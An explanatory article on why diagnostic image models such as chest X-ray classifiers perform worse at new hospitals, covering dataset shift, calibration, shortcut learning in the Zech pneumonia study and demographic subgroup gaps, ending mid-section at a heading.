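# Medical image models at new hospitals: performance gaps and how they fall across demographic groups

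## How a model is tested at home and at a new hospital

A diagnostic image model is a computer program, usually a neural network, that takes a medical image (such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a scanned tissue slide) and returns a score for a disease or finding. Developers train the model on thousands of images that already have a diagnosis, taken from their own hospital or from a public collection released by hospitals or research agencies. Other hospitals then use the model on their own patients, who may be older or sicker, and on images from different machines. Models often perform worse there than in their developers' tests, and the drop may differ by sex, age or race.

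Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Mississauga, Ontario, checked for such a loss when it considered a model that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists read the abnormal ones first. The developer reported that the model flagged 96% of abnormal X-rays and 7% of normal ones. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) tested that model, and three others trained on public datasets, on 410 X-rays from the hospital. Compared with the developers' figures, there was a gap of 20.7% in the share of abnormal X-rays caught and 10.5% in the share of normal ones cleared. The set was harder than an ordinary day's work because 160 of the images were chosen for being difficult in some way. For critical findings, which a triage tool most needs to catch, the gap in the share caught grew to 43.4%, though with 40 such images the margin of error runs from 27% to 60%. The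 test used about 1% of the X-rays that the site takes in a year.

The staff at Trillium consider those 410 X-rays internal data because they come from their own hospital, but most research papers would call them external. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) define an internal test as one that uses part of the training data that developers held back, and an external test as one that uses a completely separate dataset, such as one from another institution. Some papers use the words as a hospital would. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2023), which is about removing traces of race and gender from models, describes training on "external repositories" and evaluation on "internal" data. The word "validation" also has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers use it for tuning a model during development, while the radiology framework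 *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) uses it for a hospital's check on its own images.

Source data are the images developers gathered to build a model, whether from their own hospital or a public repository. Local data are the images from the hospital where the model will be used. A held-out test uses source images that developers kept out of training, and the performance gap is the difference between the model's results on that test and on local data. Sanayei and colleagues point out that a good result at one outside hospital does not guarantee a good result at another. The American College of Radiology, in its *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), tells practices to run their own acceptance tests before deployment.

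### Measures of performance

Somebody has to set a decision threshold to turn a model's score into a yes or no. Images that score at or above the threshold count as positive. The table shows invented results from a held-out test on 1,000 images at one threshold.

| Patients | With disease | Called positive | Sensitivity | Without disease | Called positive | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
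| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Women | 40 | 26 | 65% | 460 | 46 | 10% |
| Men | 60 | 54 | 90% | 440 | 44 | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of images with the disease that the model calls positive, here 80 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of images without the disease that it calls positive, here 90 of 900. Many papers report specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. A lower threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, so it is hard to interpret either one alone.

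AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so it does not depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 100 images with disease and 900 without make 90,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.93 would mean that the diseased image has the higher score in 83,700 of them. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the threshold is badly placed. If every score dropped by the same amount on a new scanner, AUROC would not change, but sensitivity at the old threshold could fall sharply.

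Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequency of disease. If a model is well calibrated, about half of the images with a score of 0.5 show the disease. Doctors who read the score as a risk depend on calibration, and a model with a high AUROC can still be poorly calibrated.

The lower rows of the table split the patients by sex. Sex, race and age are protected attributes, characteristics on which unequal treatment is a legal or ethical concern. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging, uses the term "sensitive attributes". A subgroup gap is the difference in a performance measure between two patient groups on the same data. In the table, sensitivity is 25 percentage points lower for women than for men, while the false positive rate is the same for both. The share of positive calls that are correct is 36% for women (26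 of 72) and 55% for men (54 of 98). Because the gap depends on the measure, any claim that a model is fair or unfair has to name the measure used.

A model can have high overall sensitivity and still miss many cases in a small group. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the lowest possible sensitivity in a group, 1 − (1 − S)/x, where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients. In the table, women make up 40 of the 100 patients with disease. If all 20 missed cases were women, overall sensitivity would still be 80%, but sensitivity for women would be 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 50%. Walston and colleagues applied the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where 47% of patients were women, and found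 that its sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. For Asian patients, who make up 14% of a typical dataset, sensitivity could be as low as zero whenever overall sensitivity is below 85%. These are mathematical limits, and the real values are probably much better. The limits for Lunit and for Asian patients are also approximate, because they use the group's share of all patients, while x should be its share of patients with the disease.

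### What differs between two hospitals

A dataset shift is any difference between source and local data that can change how a model performs. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts these shifts by what has changed. It uses X for the image, Y for the label (the diagnosis that counts as correct) and Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image records imperfectly.

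A prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), how common the disease is. Suppose the model in the table is used at a screening clinic where 20 images in 1,000 show the disease instead of 100, but diseased images look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones. Sensitivity stays at 80%, the false positive rate stays at 10%, and AUROC doesn't change. The model finds 16 of the 20 cases and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy images. So 16 of its 114 positive calls are correct, or 14%, compared with 80 of 170, or 47%, on the source data.

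Calibration does not carry over to the clinic. Suppose 20 source images scored 0.5 and 10 of them showed the disease, the correct proportion for that score. At the clinic, about 2 images with the disease and 11 without would get the same score, so a score of 0.5 would correspond to a risk of roughly 15%.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, isolated this effect by experiment. They trained networks on 30 medical classification tasks, from X-rays to endoscopy and microscopy, then drew test sets in which the most common class outnumbered the least common by up to ten to one, changing nothing else. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and the thresholds that were best on the balanced development data were no longer best on the imbalanced test sets. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share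 of positive calls that are correct, moved by as much as 0.46 from its value on the development test, while AUROC remained reliable. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

Different scanners and settings produce different images of the same body. This is called an acquisition shift, a change in P(X|Z). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports how a deployed model for finding lung nodules responded to changes in CT settings. A lower radiation dose reduced sensitivity by about 4 percentage points. Slices 5 mm thick reduced it by 19 points, or 42% of the baseline, which implies a baseline of only about 45%. An acquisition shift can affect every performance measure because it alters the model's scores, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict. One lung nodule product on the Japanese market has a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

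In a population shift, P(Z) changes, meaning that the patients differ in age, sex, race or severity of illness. When researchers tested a model for detecting neck fractures on CT in an older group of trauma patients, its sensitivity barely changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed the study, suggests that changes in ageing spines or differences in scan quality caused the drop. It also rates the study at high risk of bias because the researchers selected equal numbers of patients with and without fractures.

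Castro and colleagues note that a predictor that has captured the relation between image and label remains valid after a population shift, provided that relation is the same everywhere. This is not guaranteed for kinds of patients who were missing from the training data, and real models capture the relation imperfectly. If a model does better on some groups than on others, its overall sensitivity or AUROC will also change when the proportions of those groups change.

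In the last kind, annotation shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same image would get a different label in each place. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres that use slightly different grading scales, or that leave the labelling to senior radiologists in one place and to trainees in another. Labels for skin lesions can also come from different procedures. A dermatologist who inspects a mole through a magnifying instrument records it as benign, suspicious or malignant, whereas a biopsy establishes whether it is melanoma. If developers train a model on biopsy results and a hospital tests it against its dermatologists' impressions, the hospital will count the model's correct answers as errors wherever the dermatologists were wrong. This affects all the measures, since each compares scores with labels. A new threshold cannot fix the problem, and the hospital may have to relabel images.

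Several shifts usually occur at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a skin condition model whose source images came from consumer-grade cameras in several US clinics and whose test images came from a tele-dermatology service in Australia and New Zealand. Cameras, patients, seasons and disease rates all changed together, so a performance gap between the two collections cannot be attributed to any one of them. A model may also rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the source data but are not signs of disease, and these may be absent elsewhere.

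Comparing several measures can narrow down the cause. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained models on each of several public chest X-ray collections and tested them on the others. F1 fell much more sharply than AUROC. A change in disease prevalence alone could cause that, but the models also typically kept their sensitivity and lost specificity. More healthy images must therefore have scored above the threshold, which a change in prevalence alone cannot explain. The size of the loss depended more on which collections were used for training and testing than on the type of network.

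### How often performance falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) is the standard count of how often radiology algorithms do worse on outside data. It covers 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested a total of 86 algorithms on both source and outside data. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) did worse on the outside data. Twenty-one (24%) lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Yu and colleagues counted as a substantial loss, and another 21 lost between 0.05 and 0.10.

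The 81% figure is not as bad as it sounds, because it includes 28 algorithms whose loss was under 0.05. Some of those differences could be noise, since the outside datasets were generally smaller. In the full breakdown, which Ridley reproduced in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, 46.5% of the algorithms changed little in either direction and 4.6% improved by 0.05 or more. Yu and colleagues advise caution about the improvements, which may come from unrepresentative test sets or from images that leaked between training and test. None of the study characteristics they examined predicted the size of the loss. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, an overlapping review of papers from 2015 to 2019, found an average drop of 6% across 77 studies, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

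Newer reviews cover narrower topics and mostly find similar results. For studies published between 2022 and June 2025, Suleman and colleagues found a median loss in AUROC of about 0.03 and stress that specificity fell further, by up to 24 points. But only six studies met their criteria, and the specificity finding rests on the neck fracture model alone. Of the other three models with reported specificity, one lost a single point and two gained. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found that 35% of studies of fetal ultrasound models had included a test at a new centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 0.064. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reviewed models that predict from scans how well the cancer has responded to treatment. It found that AUROC on outside data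 drifted down between 2019 and 2026, while the developers' own results rose slightly. One exception is *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), on a rare eye cancer, in which the three models with outside tests did about as well or better in those tests, one rising from 0.864 to 0.931.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) compared AI tools already in clinical use with clinicians on the same cases across 171 studies, most of which involved imaging or other diagnostic tests. In the country or city where the tools were developed, AI was right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, AI was right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures for the two settings come from different tools and diseases, so they do not measure how much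 accuracy any one model lost when it moved.

It is much harder to find out whether such losses fall evenly across patient groups, because few studies report performance by group. Walston and colleagues examined 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by age, sex or race, but only 77 also reported the product's performance for any such group, and only 8 did so for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were no more likely than older ones to report results by group.

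Regulators' files contain even less demographic information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared up to 2023, about three-quarters of them in radiology, and found demographic details for 31 and a bias assessment for 60. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found no approved product in Japan with results by age, sex or ethnicity. The fetal ultrasound review found 11 studies (14%) that compared groups of mothers. Five of them found significant accuracy gaps of more than five percentage points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy.

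## Pneumonia detection across three American hospital systems

Pneumonia is a lung infection that often appears on a chest X-ray as a pale patch. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect it on X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from others. They knew of no earlier study that had done this in radiology. They used 158,323 frontal X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a US government research hospital in Maryland; Mount Sinai Hospital in New York; and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

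| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Share from women | 43.5% | 44.8% | 57.3% |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

Pneumonia was about 28 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH images, partly because the patients were sicker. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana X-ray came from an outpatient. The labeling rule was also looser for Mount Sinai than for NIH or Indiana. A program labeled the Mount Sinai X-rays from radiologists' reports and counted one as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The prevalence shift between these collections is therefore confounded with a population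 shift and an annotation shift.

Zech and colleagues trained three DenseNet-121 networks, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images, and one on both. For testing, they held out 20% of the patients at each of these hospitals and used all the Indiana images. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
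|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

These results allow five comparisons between a held-out test and a hospital that supplied no training images. In three, the network scored lower at the new hospital by more than chance would explain: the NIH network by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network by 0.085 at NIH, and the network trained on both by 0.116 at Indiana. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks also scored lower at Indiana, by 0.025 and 0.046, but chance could explain these drops. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, and the NIH network's confidence interval there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop.

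Calibration worsened more than AUROC. The slope of observed risk against predicted risk should be 1, but it was 10.4 for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, and 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH. Each network had learned how common pneumonia was at its own hospital, and its predicted risks were badly wrong at the other.

### How the hospital becomes a shortcut

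The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined images, much higher than anything else in the table. Within each hospital, it was only about as good at finding pneumonia as the network trained there alone, scoring 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images. Its advantage appears only when the test mixes the two hospitals, so it must come from comparing patients at one hospital with patients at the other.

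That comparison is easy if the hospital can be identified from the image. To test this, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the network also used small differences in scanning, image processing and file compression.

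Training adjusts a network until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. In the mixed training set, 34% of Mount Sinai images carried the pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of NIH images. A network can therefore greatly reduce its error by raising the score of any image that looks like a Mount Sinai X-ray, without learning anything about lungs. A pale patch in the lung and a Mount Sinai token both predict the label, and nothing in training indicates which is a sign of disease. The held-out test does not reveal the mistake, because its images come from the same two hospitals and the token predicts the label there too.

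### Ranking patients by hospital alone

A "model" that ignores the image and scores each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate shows how much can be gained this way. It gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a score of 0.342 and every NIH X-ray a score of 0.012. When AUROC compares a pair of images, a tie counts as half. The two collections together hold 15,868 images with pneumonia, of which 14,515 (91.5%) are from Mount Sinai, and 138,648 images without it, of which 110,767 (79.9%) are from NIH.

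| Image with pneumonia from | Image without pneumonia from | Share of pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.915 × 0.201 = 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 0.085 × 0.799 = 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.085 × 0.201 = 1.7% | Wrong |

The AUROC is 0.731 + ½ × (0.184 + 0.068) = 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 with the same rule on their held-out images, presumably because the pneumonia rates there differed slightly from those in the full collections. The trained network reached 0.931. Chance is 0.5, so a rule that doesn't use the X-ray accounts for 0.36 of the network's 0.43 gain over chance.

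The same table explains nearly all of the rest of the AUROC. Suppose the network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ordered the images within each hospital as well as it did in the separate tests. It would rank all of the 73.1% of pairs correctly, plus 0.805 of the pairs within Mount Sinai and 0.733 of those within NIH. Its AUROC would be 0.731 + 0.148 + 0.050 = 0.929, almost exactly what the network achieved.

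No real hospital has this pooled mixture of patients. At a threshold that caught 95% of pneumonias, the network correctly classified 71% of the images without pneumonia as negative in the pooled test, but only 23% at NIH and 45% at Mount Sinai at that same sensitivity.

### Why the gain vanishes at a third hospital

Ranking by hospital gives every Indiana image the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals still reached 0.815 there because it had also learned something about lungs. That is higher than the single-hospital networks scored at Indiana, though the margins of error overlap. Adding the second hospital did not clearly harm the network, but it made the held-out test result far too optimistic as an estimate of performance elsewhere.

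The naming network shows that the image contains information identifying the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the split of the pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The last column below, calculated as in the previous table, shows the result of ranking the pooled images by hospital alone.

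| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the held-out test | AUROC at Indiana | Ranking by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

With equal rates, performance at Indiana was almost the same as on the held-out data. As the rates moved apart, the held-out result rose and the Indiana result fell. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. The fall is less certain because the margins of error at Indiana are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the first row, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced row).

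### Shortcuts inside one hospital

A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients can still have this problem. A network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

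Models can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network trained on the NIH images had an AUROC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. Patients without a drain are the ones who may still need the diagnosis. Testing the model at another hospital might not reveal this shortcut, because doctors almost everywhere use drains to treat pneumothorax.

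Newer models can still rely on shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tested a pneumothorax classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large pretrained model for medical images. On a balanced test set, the classifier overestimated risk for patients with a drain and underestimated it for patients without one. A patient's race or sex can also serve as a shortcut, because networks can detect both from an X-ray (demographic encoding). So can the marks that a laboratory's staining and scanning leave on tissue slides.

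A patient's medical history may be another. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used X-rays of returning patients at a Boston hospital. They first trained text classifiers to predict X-ray findings using only discharge summaries from earlier stays. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.751 for oedema (fluid in the lungs) and 0.712 for pneumothorax, but only 0.592 for pneumonia. They then grouped patients by predicted risk and tested an image network on each group. For oedema, the network's AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest.

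Wang and colleagues paired each X-ray that showed a finding with one that did not, choosing patients whose earlier notes indicated nearly the same risk so that knowing their history would not help tell the two apart. The network's AUROC fell for all 13 findings, including from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

They also tried keeping all the images and weighting each one by P(Y) / P(Y|C), the overall frequency of its label divided by the label's frequency among patients with the same history. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of all patients but in 40% of those with a certain history. In that group, an image with the finding gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and an image without it gets 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After weighting, 10% of the group has the finding, the same as among all patients. AUROC again fell for all 13 findings, but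 by less, and only six of the drops were larger than chance would explain.

Shortcuts may not account for all of these drops. The matched set keeps nearly all the X-rays with the finding, but its X-rays without the finding come mainly from high-risk patients. Those patients may have abnormal-looking chests for other reasons, which would make the task harder even for a network that used no shortcut. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open. Under either explanation, a hospital whose patients have different histories should expect a different AUROC from the one in the developer's test.

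### Retests on public collections

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of Edinburgh, repeated the cross-hospital test with newer networks. The researchers used the NIH images and three other public collections: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They trained seven types of network to detect five abnormalities and the label "no finding". They used only X-rays taken from back to front, to remove one known difference between hospitals. The networks trained on NIH images had AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.921 on held-out NIH images, 0.723 to 0.895 on PadChest, 0.506 to 0.685 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.484 to 0.538 on CheXpert.

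The CheXpert figures are no better than guessing, and other work contradicts them. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, also tested NIH-trained networks on CheXpert and got AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, but gave no margins of error. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH images and found that its AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 on CheXpert X-rays labelled by a panel of radiologists. Since all three studies moved models between the same two hospitals, the Edinburgh study's poor results probably have more to do with how it prepared the images and labels than with the hospitals themselves. Its results also varied a lot between networks, with two networks trained on CheXpert scoring 0.543 and 0.880 on the same PadChest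 images.

Over the ten comparable findings, the network's AUROC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think the reason may be that the Hanoi labels were cleaner, since five radiologists agreed on each one. A program extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, and some of the network's predictions that were counted as errors at NIH were probably correct.

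The thresholds transferred much less well than the rankings. With the thresholds chosen at NIH, the DenseNet's sensitivity fell from 42% at NIH to under 1% at Stanford for oedema, and from 41% to 14% for an enlarged heart, although the AUROC for both findings stayed above 0.82. In the Edinburgh study, the thresholds were usually too lenient instead, with sensitivity above 90% and very low specificity. An imported threshold can be too strict or too lenient, so a hospital has to check it on its own images.

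Some developers show a heat map beside each result so that doctors can check whether the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues found that these maps are a poor guard against errors, because the maps for false alarms were usually concentrated on the chest just as much as those for correct findings. The network's confidence was a better indicator of errors, though a modest one.

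The Edinburgh study also repeated the naming test, using a network to identify which of the four collections an X-ray came from. Even though the study was restricted to one X-ray view, the network correctly identified the source of all the NIH and MIMIC-CXR images, 99.9% of the PadChest images and 89.7% of the CheXpert images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Two radiologists then checked the labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of the six labels. Each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels from each collection. Agreement was lowest for lung cancer, pneumonia and pneumothorax; for pneumonia it was between 15% and 45%. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so not every mismatch is a labelling error. But many probably were, because the original report supported the radiologist for 64 of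 the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist rejected the label. A common mistake was to read a phrase like "no evidence of pneumonia" as a positive finding. Because the sample had equal numbers of each label, these rates do not apply to the full collections.

### Results by sex and age

Zech and colleagues reported the ages and sexes of patients at each site, but not their race, and gave no AUROC or error rate for any demographic group. Their study therefore cannot show whether performance fell equally for men and women, or for young and old patients, when a network was tested at a new hospital. The Indiana data would have been too limited for this comparison, with 39 pneumonia images and the patient's sex recorded for under a third of X-rays.

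The Edinburgh study broke down its results by demographic group for a DenseNet-161 tested on held-out images from the collection it was trained on. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six labels, with each group's share of the collection in brackets. It omits MIMIC-CXR because those images came without patients' ages or sexes.

| Group | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.798 (34%) | 0.901 (45%) | 0.913 (53%) |
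| Men | 0.853 (66%) | 0.933 (55%) | 0.958 (47%) |
| Under 40 | 0.597 (19%) | 0.851 (32%) | 0.682 (6%) |
| 40 to 64 | 0.883 (49%) | 0.938 (56%) | 0.966 (31%) |
| 65 and over | 0.746 (32%) | 0.612 (12%) | 0.824 (63%) |

Performance was worse for women than for men in all three collections, and best for patients aged 40 to 64. At the chosen thresholds, women mostly had more false positives. In CheXpert, the false positive rate was 43% for women and 20% for men, while sensitivity was slightly higher for women (78% against 75%). In the NIH images, women had both a higher false positive rate and lower sensitivity. The false positive rate was over 70% for patients under 40 in every collection, and 90% for patients 65 and over in the NIH images.

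The researchers attribute these gaps to the groups being under-represented in the training data. That fits the NIH images, where patients aged 65 and over are the smallest age group and have the lowest AUROC. It does not fit PadChest, where results were worse for women although they are the majority, and where patients aged 65 and over had a lower AUROC than the 40 to 64 group despite being twice as numerous. Some groups are small, and the figures have no margins of error. Every result comes from a model's own source data, so the table shows which groups had worse results there, but not whether the gaps widened at another hospital.

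## A Boston hospital's chest X-ray model applied to veterans

Researchers have to break down results by patient group at both hospitals to learn whether gaps between groups change at the new one. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) did this for sex and age in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*. They posted a preprint in 2024, and the final version is in a February 2026 journal issue. Their model was a DenseNet-121 (the type of network Zech and colleagues used) trained on MIMIC-CXR, the public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested it on 259,361 X-rays of outpatients from the Boston branch of the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health service for military veterans.

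### Two groups of patients in one city

| | MIMIC-CXR (source) | Veterans (local) |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 377,110 | 259,361 |
| Patients | 65,379 | 35,771 |
| Years | 2011–2016 | 2010–2022 |
| Women, share of patients | 47.4% | 6.7% |
| Studies from patients aged 50 or under | 22.7% | 9.4% |
| Studies from patients aged 51 to 60 | 18.3% | 13.5% |
| Studies from patients aged 61 to 80 | 41.4% | 59.4% |
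| Studies from patients over 80 | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Front-to-back view | 39.0% | 0.3% |
| Back-to-front view | 25.5% | 20.3% |
| Side views | 31.3% | 19.4% |
| View not recorded | 4.2% | 61.5% |

Here, a study means one visit to the X-ray room, which often produces more than one image. The figures for views come from the preprint by Chandrashekar and colleagues. The heart looks larger on front-to-back X-rays, which technicians usually take with a portable machine when the patient is too ill to stand. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the veterans' X-rays with a recorded view were front-to-back.

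The study describes MIMIC-CXR as an inpatient collection, which is only partly right. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), who introduced the collection in *MIMIC-CXR*, describe its patients as people who came to the hospital's emergency department. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, about 100,000 of the X-rays belong to patients seen only in that department. Even so, the veterans were probably less acutely ill on average than the MIMIC-CXR patients. They were also older and nearly all men, and their X-rays cover seven more years. The veterans' data therefore combine a population shift with an acquisition shift, and the study cannot separate the two.

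### Results for the 14 labels

The network's AUROC was lower on the veterans for 10 of the 14 labels and higher for the other four. The table lists the labels from the largest gap to the smallest, and a negative gap means that the network did better on the veterans. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the network were equally good in both places. The last column gives a second result for the veterans, using labels from a different program.

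| Label | Held-out test | Veterans | Performance gap | P | Veterans, CheXbert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.727 | 0.519 | 0.208 | <0.001 | 0.600 |
| Fracture | 0.714 | 0.619 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.622 |
| Support devices | 0.876 | 0.793 | 0.083 | <0.001 | 0.804 |
| Lung lesion | 0.722 | 0.647 | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.652 |
| Other pleural findings | 0.806 | 0.746 | 0.060 | 0.419 | 0.739 |
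| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.793 | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.078 | 0.862 |
| Oedema | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.038 | 0.180 | 0.854 |
| Pneumonia | 0.713 | 0.683 | 0.030 | 0.338 | 0.755 |
| No finding | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.025 | 0.338 | 0.790 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid) | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.016 | 0.712 | 0.811 |
| Lung opacity | 0.705 | 0.716 | −0.011 | 0.543 | 0.736 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.894 | 0.920 | −0.026 | 0.266 | 0.927 |
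| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.762 | 0.801 | −0.039 | 0.108 | 0.802 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.813 | 0.868 | −0.055 | 0.421 | 0.898 |

The average gap was 0.039, or 0.025 without enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the structures next to it). The lower figure is close to the median loss of about 0.03 that Suleman and colleagues found in recent radiology studies.

Only two of the gaps, for enlarged cardiomediastinum and support devices, were larger than chance would explain. The support devices label covers tubes, wires and pacemakers. Breathing tubes are more common in hospital patients and pacemakers in outpatients, so the label may refer to different objects in the two collections. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not test this.

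The other 12 gaps may not be zero. The held-out test had only 293 patients, many of them X-rayed repeatedly, so its AUROCs are imprecise no matter how many veterans the comparison includes. For fractures, the P-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly −0.01 to 0.20, so the network could be just as good at finding fractures in veterans, or far worse.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also give AUROCs for the whole of MIMIC-CXR, including the images used for training. Compared with those, the network did worse on the veterans for 12 labels instead of 10, and the average gap was larger, at 0.063. The held-out figures give the fair comparison, because a network usually does better on images it was trained on.

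To explain the four gains, the researchers suggest that outpatient X-rays may be better quality, because staff take them in a controlled setting and the patients are less ill. The researchers did not measure image quality.

### How much depends on the labels

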